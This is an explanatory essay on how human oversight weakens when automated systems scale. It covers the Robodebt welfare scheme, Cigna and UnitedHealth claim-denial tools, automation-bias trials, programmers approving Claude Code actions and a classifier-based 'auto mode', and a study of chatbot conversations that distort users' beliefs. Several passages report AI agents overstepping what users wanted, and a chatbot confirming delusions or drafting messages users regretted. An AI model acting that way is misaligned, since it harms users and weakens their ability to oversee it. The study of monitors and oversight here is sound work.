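Carney's rulings reached people who might have acted on them. Renée Leon, who replaced Campbell as head of Human Services in 2017, read about one of them in early 2018 and asked her chief lawyer whether the department had made an error. The lawyer assured her that it had not, and later told her that the scheme was lawful. The Commission found that the lawyer had no reasonable basis for such confidence.

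In April 2018 Carney published his argument in an article. It strengthened the doubts of Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services who had already asked to seek outside legal advice and been refused. That July a more senior colleague approved the request, and the law firm Clayton Utz sent draft advice in August. Nobody had the draft finalised or gave it to the minister. More than a year later, the government was still raising debts by averaging.

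### The court cases that ended it

Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free legal help, had concluded early that the scheme was unlawful. After lobbying the government and speaking to the press without success, it decided to bring test cases. Madeleine Masterton applied to the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. The Commission found that the government was trying to avoid a judgment on averaging. In March, Leon also persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a new report, arguing that it might influence the court.

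The Masterton case nevertheless forced the department to seek outside legal advice. On 27 March 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor, which acts for the government in court, gave draft advice that Masterton had good prospects of success. It recommended consulting senior counsel before deciding what to do about the scheme as a whole. The department took five months to prepare its questions for the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer. His opinion arrived on 24 September, but the minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of it until 29 October.

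By then a second legal-aid client, Deanna Amato, had brought her own case, and a barrister had advised that the government had no arguable defence. Robert told Leon on 8 November to stop using averaged tax data to raise debts. The government conceded Amato's case and, according to Carney (2020), abandoned the scheme the next morning, 19 November. The court concluded her case that month with consent orders, on terms that both sides had agreed. The remaining parts of Robodebt closed on 30 June 2020.

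The minister gave the order to stop, but the litigants had made it hard for him to defend continuing. Amato did not need the department's permission to question the scheme's legality, and the department could not move her to another team. It could set aside its lawyers' advice for years, but once she had sued, it had to offer the court a defence or concede. Even so, the announcement came almost eight months after the draft advice on Masterton and more than two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling.

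Estimates of the harm vary partly because they count different things. Victoria Legal Aid counts more than half a million inaccurate debts, and one person could have several. Templeman (2023), a member of parliament, put the number of people affected at about 435,000 and the unlawful debts at A$1.8 billion. Some people never paid, but the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and it was confident that there were other such deaths.

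Robodebt also lost roughly A$565 million. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion but saved about A$406 million, and it spent about A$971 million on running the scheme and winding it up. It kept Robodebt going for years on the basis of forecast savings that mostly never materialized, which weakens the idea that efficiency makes automation irresistible. Officials under pressure to deliver a budget had strong reasons to protect the forecast.

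### Warnings as evidence

A class action began on the day Robert announced the change, and the government settled it in 2020 for a reported A$1.2 billion. The claimants did not yet know how much officials had known. According to the blog North Coast Voices, the government had kept documents from them, in many cases by claiming legal privilege, which it could not do at the Royal Commission. The claimants then used the Commission's evidence to appeal against the original settlement. They wanted to argue that senior officials had committed misfeasance in public office, which broadly means knowingly abusing their powers. The government agreed to a further settlement in 2025.

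The early objections mattered most as evidence later. The lawyers' advice of 2014 did not prevent Robodebt, but it helped to prove that officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme started. Taylor's email established that the head of the department had received a detailed warning by January 2017. The department did not appeal against the first of Carney's rulings, and the official responsible for appeals accepted before the Commission that this amounted to admitting the ruling was correct.

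The evidence that the objectors helped win the court cases is much weaker than the evidence that they influenced the Commission. Victoria Legal Aid had formed its own view of the law, and because the government conceded Amato's claim, no judge had to choose between Carney's reasoning and the department's. Carney's rulings and article may still have encouraged the people who brought the challenge.

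An internal warning is useful as evidence only if somebody writes it down, it survives, and an investigator can obtain it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that it issued 180 notices requiring people to produce documents, and that the government handed over more than 958,000. The inquiry also depended a good deal on luck, because the Labor Party had promised it while in opposition and then won the 2022 election. Taylor gave evidence that December, nearly seven years after her first complaints. If the previous government had stayed in power, her emails might not have become public.

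Some officials avoided leaving a record. Campbell decided that the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers should not deliver a critical report they had nearly finished. Social Services paid for the Clayton Utz advice but left it as a draft. In 2017 the government's legal coordination office asked whether the scheme raised a significant legal issue, then decided not to pursue the matter after a conversation that nobody recorded. It is therefore useful for an objector to insist on a written reply, even if she expects the answer to be no.

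The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would make such objections harder to suppress. It proposed that legal advice on whether a new policy needs legislation accompany the proposal to Cabinet, that Social Services finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level welfare rulings. It also recommended that the government consider creating or expanding a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, cautioned that their effect would depend on the will of the government of the day.

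A sealed chapter of the report contained referrals of individuals for possible civil or criminal action. Of the officials who had objected, Taylor received the Medal of the Order of Australia for her service to public administration, while Blake is suing the Commonwealth in the Federal Court. According to Neilson, Blake alleges that before she testified, a director warned her that she could lose her job if her evidence was untrue, and that after she testified, managers began checking more of her work. The court has yet to decide her claims. If they are true, describing the scheme was risky for an official even after the government had abandoned it.

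## Doctors who sign automated insurance denials

Robodebt's designers removed staff from most decisions. American health insurers have less freedom to do this when they refuse to pay for care on medical grounds, because many states require a doctor to make the final decision. Insurers employ doctors called medical directors for this. The insurer needs a medical director's signature on every such denial, so she seems better placed than an Australian compliance officer. But the insurer also decides how many denials she handles in a day, and if it sets the number high enough, she won't have time to review them before signing.

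### How PxDx works

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, has used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") for more than a decade. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated it in 2023, using internal company records and interviews with former staff. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that it thinks justify each one. When a doctor bills Cigna for treating a patient, software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial and adds it to a batch for a medical director. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting fifty denials took about ten seconds. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors saw no patient records.

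According to the company's records, its doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, explained to ProPublica why it saved money. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars. Many claims were for no more than that, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay them. PxDx made denials cheap enough to be worthwhile. In 2014, Cigna was paying for a certain nerve test without reviewing the claims. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although the officials acknowledged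 that this would "create a negative customer experience".

The cost of a doctor's time had therefore protected patients, although nobody had intended it to. This is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit control. Cigna needed expensive human work to refuse a claim, and when it needed less of that work, it refused more claims. Under the old arrangement, Cigna presumably also paid for some tests that patients didn't need. Muney defends PxDx on those grounds, saying that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care.

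Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. His doctor had ordered the test to check for vitamin D deficiency, which it confirmed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency, although such a record would have required a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical records and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

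### Cigna's reply

In a rebuttal that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence and applies to about 50 low-cost procedures. It said PxDx never prevents treatment, because the patient has already had it. According to Cigna, the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and its denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. A doctor whose claim is denied can resubmit it with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied service.

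If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, it would have checked about five million claims in those two months, and Cigna would have paid most of them quickly. Cigna is right that matching codes is not machine learning, but a rule a computer follows to sort claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

But none of this explains how a doctor could review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Cigna maintains that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but Muney told ProPublica that PxDx denials are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

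### A doctor who took too long

Debby Day worked as a medical director at Cigna from 2005 to 2022. She handled more serious cases than those in PxDx, many of them prior authorisations, in which a patient's doctor asks the insurer to approve an expensive drug or operation in advance. Nurses screened the requests and could approve them, but Day had to decide those they wanted to deny or were unsure about. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) told her story for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*.

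Day did not object to denials in general. She once wrote a policy to restrict an immune treatment that some doctors were giving to patients who didn't need it. She says the policy saved millions of dollars and that Cigna rewarded her with bonuses and stock options. But she checked the nurses' work closely, and says she found serious mistakes. In one case, a nurse had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn baby's, which would probably have led Cigna to refuse the baby an epilepsy evaluation. In another, a nurse recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient who had injured a hip.

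Cigna gave each type of case a "handle time", which was four minutes for a prior authorisation in early 2022. It described this as the average time its doctors took, while Day and others understood it as a maximum. A monthly dashboard, which Cigna sent to more than 70 doctors, gave each of them a score. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters tried a formula of their own:

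score = (number of cases × minutes allotted to each) / minutes worked

This formula exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. Suppose a doctor works 160 hours in a month and handles only cases allotted four minutes each. If she spends eight minutes on each, she finishes 1,200 and scores 50%. To reach 70%, she has to cut her average to about 5.7 minutes. The formula gives her no credit for finding a mistake.

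In a 2019 email, Day's manager told her that case volume was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. In October 2020, Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. She refused to change how she worked. When she appealed to human resources, an employee replied that Day's supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but had to hold everyone to the metrics. Day says that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. She became depressed, worked part-time for several months, and retired in late spring 2022.

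Cigna called her a "disgruntled former employee" and said its ethics channels had found no wrongdoing. It told the reporters it expected thorough reviews, did not tie pay to handle times, and used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It later said managers might use the figures to discuss a doctor who differed greatly from her peers. Cigna also called the reporters' copy of the dashboard inaccurate, without saying how, and said it was "reassessing its use" of the dashboard because of the confusion it had caused.

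Cigna argued that pressure to be fast could not encourage denials, because approving everything would be even faster. That may be true of an insurer's work as a whole, but the nurses had already approved the easy cases. According to Day and another former medical director, the files that reached them came with wording for a denial, which they could paste in. A doctor who disagreed with the nurse had to do more work. Neither Cigna nor its critics has published figures on how long approvals and denials took.

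No one else has confirmed the mistakes Day says she caught, but the emails and a recorded call with her supervisor support her account of the pressure. If she is right, she stopped a number of wrongful denials. She kept working in her own way for about a year and a half after the warning. Her refusal had no known effect on her colleagues' cases. It may have had a wider effect only after she left, when she spoke to reporters and Cigna said it was reconsidering the dashboard.

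### How many reviewers careful work requires

If an insurer issues D denials an hour and a careful review takes m minutes, the number of reviewers it needs is:

N = D × m / 60

An insurer with 600 denials an hour to review needs 40 reviewers who do nothing else if each denial is to get four minutes. With only ten reviewers, each denial gets 60 × 10 / 600 = 1 minute. The table uses the same four-minute standard and keeps the staff at ten.

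| Denials an hour | Reviewers needed | Time per denial with ten reviewers | Most that ten reviewers can examine carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 4 minutes | 100% |
| 600 | 40 | 1 minute | 25% |
| 3,000 | 200 | 12 seconds | 5% |
| 30,000 | 2,000 | 1.2 seconds | 0.5% |

By the same standard of four minutes each, careful review of Cigna's 300,000 PxDx denials would have taken 20,000 hours instead of 100. That is full-time work for about 63 doctors over two months. The dashboard listed only a few more doctors than that, and they had all their other work to do. Four minutes may be too long for a simple blood test, but even at one minute each, the denials would have occupied about 16 doctors full-time.

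Suppose 5% of the proposed denials are wrong, and a doctor who examines a file carefully catches 80% of the mistakes. At 150 denials an hour, the ten reviewers catch six of the 7.5 mistakes. At 600, there are 30 mistakes, and they still catch only six, because they can examine only 150 files an hour. At 3,000, they catch six out of 150. The reviewers are as competent and conscientious as before, but they now miss almost every mistake. The same arithmetic applies to programmers who approve AI-written code.

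Under PxDx, doctors sign the files that nobody has time to read, and the patient or the patient's doctor pays for any mistake. If the insurer instead had to pay every claim that a doctor had not examined, a shortage of doctors would cost the insurer money and give it a reason to hire more.

### Experiments on automation bias

Giving reviewers more time would not solve the whole problem, because they would still be prone to automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They asked 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy,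 compared with about 85% for those who received correct suggestions. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

The trial was small and used invented cases, so the exact figure may not apply to real reviews at an insurer. But the doctors had recent training and no production target, which should have made them better reviewers than a medical director with a queue of cases to clear.

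In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues reported a much larger randomised experiment, in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Requiring some participants to correct any mistake they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI found more of the errors than those who liked it. Few participants were experts and little depended on their answers, but the result suggests that the problem Day complained about went beyond the number of cases. If disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, reviewers will agree more often, so an insurer that wants honest reviews could require as much work for a denial as for an approval.

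### Two insurers in court

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in 2023. Many of their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the software. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He wrote that Cigna was letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language.

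In this preliminary ruling, the judge considered only whether the patients had made a plausible claim. He dismissed some of their other claims and removed three plaintiffs because Cigna said that PxDx had not handled their cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients can find it hard to prove otherwise. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them represent everyone in the same position.

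UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, faces a similar case over a tool called nH Predict. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The tool compares a patient with six million others in a database to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

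The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors' judgement. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, they also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a critic of the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that there was a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that is right, the staff had even less freedom than Day, who could reach any decision she liked as long as she was quick. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), it says that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that staff use nH Predict to help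 plan patients' care.

Press reports often repeat the plaintiffs' claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base that figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports their allegation that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those numbers, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 9,980 denials could be much lower, though they could still include thousands of mistakes that nobody has looked for.

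In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but he allowed two that rest on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth's documents had told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to disclose how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and who sat on the company's AI Review Board. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended how much care patients should get, but it does not have to reveal the source code. The court noted that, according to an October 2024 Senate report, the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict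 and naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool.

As of October 2026, the court has not certified a class or decided whether the allegations are true. At a hearing on 1 September, it allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026). In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 31 December as the deadline for the motion to certify a class and December 2027 as the earliest date for a trial, but the September changes may delay both. Any trial would come years after Lokken's injury in 2022. Lawsuits may eventually force insurers to change how they use such systems, but lawsuits are far too slow to help a patient who has to leave a nursing home next week.

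### What the new laws require

California has tried to close the gap that PxDx exposed with SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025 that covers software insurers use to review whether care is necessary. According to the California Department of Insurance's *SB 1120 Guidance*, this software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, base its decision solely on data about groups, or replace a health care provider's decision. The California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024) allows only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, to refuse a request.

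The law makes it harder for an insurer to argue that a doctor's click is enough. But it sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of cases per doctor. An insurer could give its doctors the complete file and four minutes to read it, and a regulator would have trouble showing that the software had made the decision. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan.

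The federal government has extended prior authorisation to traditional Medicare, which had rarely used it. WISeR, a pilot that began in January 2026 and is due to run for six years, covers selected services in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. Private contractors review requests using AI "along with human clinical review" (CGS Medicare, *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*). *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (Cottrill, Fuglesten Biniek and colleagues, 2026) points out that prior authorisation can reduce unnecessary care but can also delay or deny needed care.

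The contractors earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to deny requests. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tries to offset this by making them pay for processing every resubmission and withholding payment for any denial overturned on appeal. This is a better design than asking reviewers to be careful, because mistakes cost the contractor money, but it works only if people challenge the mistakes. In Medicare Advantage in 2023, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. At those rates, a WISeR contractor would lose its payment on only about one denial in ten.

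The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

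"Support" could include enough time, but the Act doesn't specify how much. Training on AI did not stop doctors in the Pakistani trial from following bad suggestions, which suggests that awareness is also a weak remedy. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but not the handling of private claims, so it might not cover a European version of PxDx.

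### Whether requiring a human does more harm than good

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks laws of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot supervise algorithms as these policies expect. In his view, an oversight rule then gives the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system it could not otherwise defend, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

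Green was writing about governments, but his argument fits PxDx well. The doctor's signature implied to patients that a physician had found their test unnecessary. A former official who helped conceive the arrangement said Cigna's lawyers had approved it, and the company later relied on the doctors' involvement in court. If the letters had said that a computer had failed to match two codes, more patients might have appealed. A doctor who signs such letters while privately disapproving of them makes the system look more careful than it is. She might do more good by refusing, although Cigna had dozens of other doctors who could sign instead.

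Some human reviews do work. The independent reviewer in van Terheyden's case found the mistake because that reviewer read the medical records and did not work for Cigna. Day says she found mistakes when she took the time to look for them. Abolishing the veto would also weaken the lawsuits, since the courts in both cases have relied on the insurers' own promises that people would decide.

Green would also keep human review, but he would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its overseers can do their job, before the public or its representatives approve the system. An insurer could meet a similar requirement by slipping a few hundred denials that independent doctors know to be wrong into the ordinary queue and counting how many its medical directors stop. Stopping most of them would be good evidence that the reviews were real. If the directors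 stopped almost none, a regulator could order the insurer to hire more doctors or pay the claims.

Such a test would also protect a doctor like Day, because her employer would have to measure the mistakes she prevented as well as the time she took. But an insurer that profits from quick denials has little reason to run it voluntarily. The doctors can't impose it themselves, and under the present rules, one who slows down to do the job properly may leave more files for the others to sign.

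## Programmers who approve the work of AI agents

Cigna's dashboard pushed its doctors to work quickly, but programmers who use AI agents often relax their checks without anyone telling them to. These programmers are experts in the work they supervise and can stop an agent with a keystroke, which ought to make them better overseers than a doctor with a batch of codes to sign. Companies keep detailed logs of how people use these agents, so researchers can track how their checking changes over time.

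### Where a programmer can step in

A programmer gives an AI coding agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault in a payment form. The agent then reads files, edits them and runs commands on her computer. One such agent is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Its original settings made it ask for approval before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

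The programmer can approve the request, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. She can write rules that approve some commands in advance, or turn the requests off altogether. Before the work starts, she can ask for a plan and reject it. She can interrupt the agent while it is working.

When the code is ready, the programmer or the agent submits it as a pull request, a proposal to change the code her team shares. A colleague can read the change, comment on it, ask for corrections, and approve or reject it. After someone merges the change, the team can still revert, or undo, it. Reverting usually fixes a faulty form, but it won't restore a customer database that the agent deleted an hour earlier. Permission requests are meant to prevent that kind of damage.

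### Approving without looking

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfectly attentive programmer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to judge.

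To test their attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

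The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a destructive command. Programmers guarding their own work may do better. But low stakes do not easily explain why the testers got worse during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting a feature that replaces the approval requests. It says that teams using the feature produce about 25% more pull requests.

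Many users had already stopped checking. By June 2026, 62% of them had at some point switched off approval requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, examines risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude then tries another way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those it missed.

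On those figures, a typical user is safer with the classifier than with her own veto, but Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that for someone who carefully checks every action, the new mode is "arguably a regression". In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A programmer who asks Claude to tidy up a pull request knows whether she meant it to overwrite the project's history, whereas the classifier has to infer this from what she typed.

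Auto mode also changes who sets the standard for approving actions. Users can add their own rules, but Anthropic, which supplies the agent, writes the classifier's instructions for interpreting actions and deciding what counts as permission. Programmers who used to make these decisions themselves now rely on Anthropic to make them well.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does before it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

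Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Some of the change may have little to do with trust, because the original settings required approval for everything and people may have taken time to adjust them. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the interruptions less weight, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

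The increase could disappear if researchers counted actions instead of turns. If a new user's turns contained ten actions each and an experienced user's contained twenty, the new user would interrupt five times per 1,000 actions and the experienced user 4.5 times. These action counts are invented, but Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

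Watching is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that is slowly going off course, because the programmer has several minutes to notice. It offers little protection against a command that deletes a database in a second. The experiment is good evidence that people pay less attention to individual commands as the requests pile up. The rejected plans suggest that they still judge the direction of the work. It is unclear whether their interruptions catch the mistakes they would otherwise have approved.

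### A company that doubled its output

Code review gives people more time to think, but it too has become less thorough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from a panel of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

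By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and estimated that AI use had raised it by about half, though developers had not been randomly assigned to use AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

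The table applies these percentages to a company that starts with 100 pull requests.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing in total than before, including about two-thirds more reviews with comments, but the number of changes that no person had reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She may have read those changes carefully, but a silent approval doesn't show whether she did.

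The reviewers do not seem to have been especially trusting of AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled ones also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Reviewers were checking a smaller share of the work because there was so much more of it, just as insurance reviewers have less time per file when denials multiply.

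Individual reviewers chose to approve changes without commenting; the technology chief had asked for more merged code but had not asked for less review. Later, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so not all of the loosening was the reviewers' choice. This shortened the average wait, but the wait for a review with comments was still longer than before the surge.

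### What a flat revert rate can show

The drop in human review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If reduced review had let through a lot of code that broke immediately, it should have shown up in at least one of these measures.

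But even if the rate of bad changes stays constant, their number grows with the total. He and colleagues estimate that with AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer's reverts rose by a factor of 1.4 and their pull requests by a factor of 1.8, so the revert rate fell even though the company had more mistakes to undo.

A team also has to notice a fault before it can revert the change that caused it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and needlessly complicated code that works may never cause an incident that someone can trace to it. With fewer people reading the code, some faults might take longer to find, which would keep the revert rate low even if there were more faults. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss such defects and cannot rule out a loss of quality.

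Review also teaches colleagues how the code works. If a team merges a thousand flawless changes that nobody has read, its revert rate will be zero, but its members will understand less of their own product. They would then find it harder to take the work back from AI.

### How far the pattern extends

The company He and colleagues studied was unusually keen on AI. Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that share hardly changed over time. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

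Review was much rarer for the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, whose review rate fell below 30%. They were already getting less review than others in early 2024, when their rate was about 50% and the researchers could not yet detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI probably widened an existing gap.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source work, found that when people wrote pull requests with AI, projects closed most of them without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI. This is worrying because a newcomer's code would normally seem to need the most checking, although some of these changes may have been trivial.

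The share of code that AI writes varies widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is self-reported and counts lines of code, not decisions, and Anthropic's engineers still chose most of the goals. Outside the AI companies the share was much lower, at least at the start of 2026. Fortune (2026) cited a study in the journal *Science* that estimated AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

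Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck in its work. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. In a retrospective test, the company estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. It would be useful alongside human review but riskier as a replacement, because the models that write and check the code come from the same developer and might share some blind spots.

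### Conversations that users rate highly

People may not object to losing control if they like what they get in return. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors found some evidence of this among users of the company's chatbot. They used AI models to classify about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values.

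The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next. They rated a conversation as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a user's delusions or the user let it make decisions in many parts of their life. Of the three types of potential harm, distorted beliefs were the most common at the severe level, with a rate of 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would fall into this category.

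The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found evidence that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted out of line with their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages the chatbot drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to say so.

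In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and an immediate rating cannot capture later regret. Still, a company that trains its chatbot to earn such ratings could encourage the dependence that worried the researchers.

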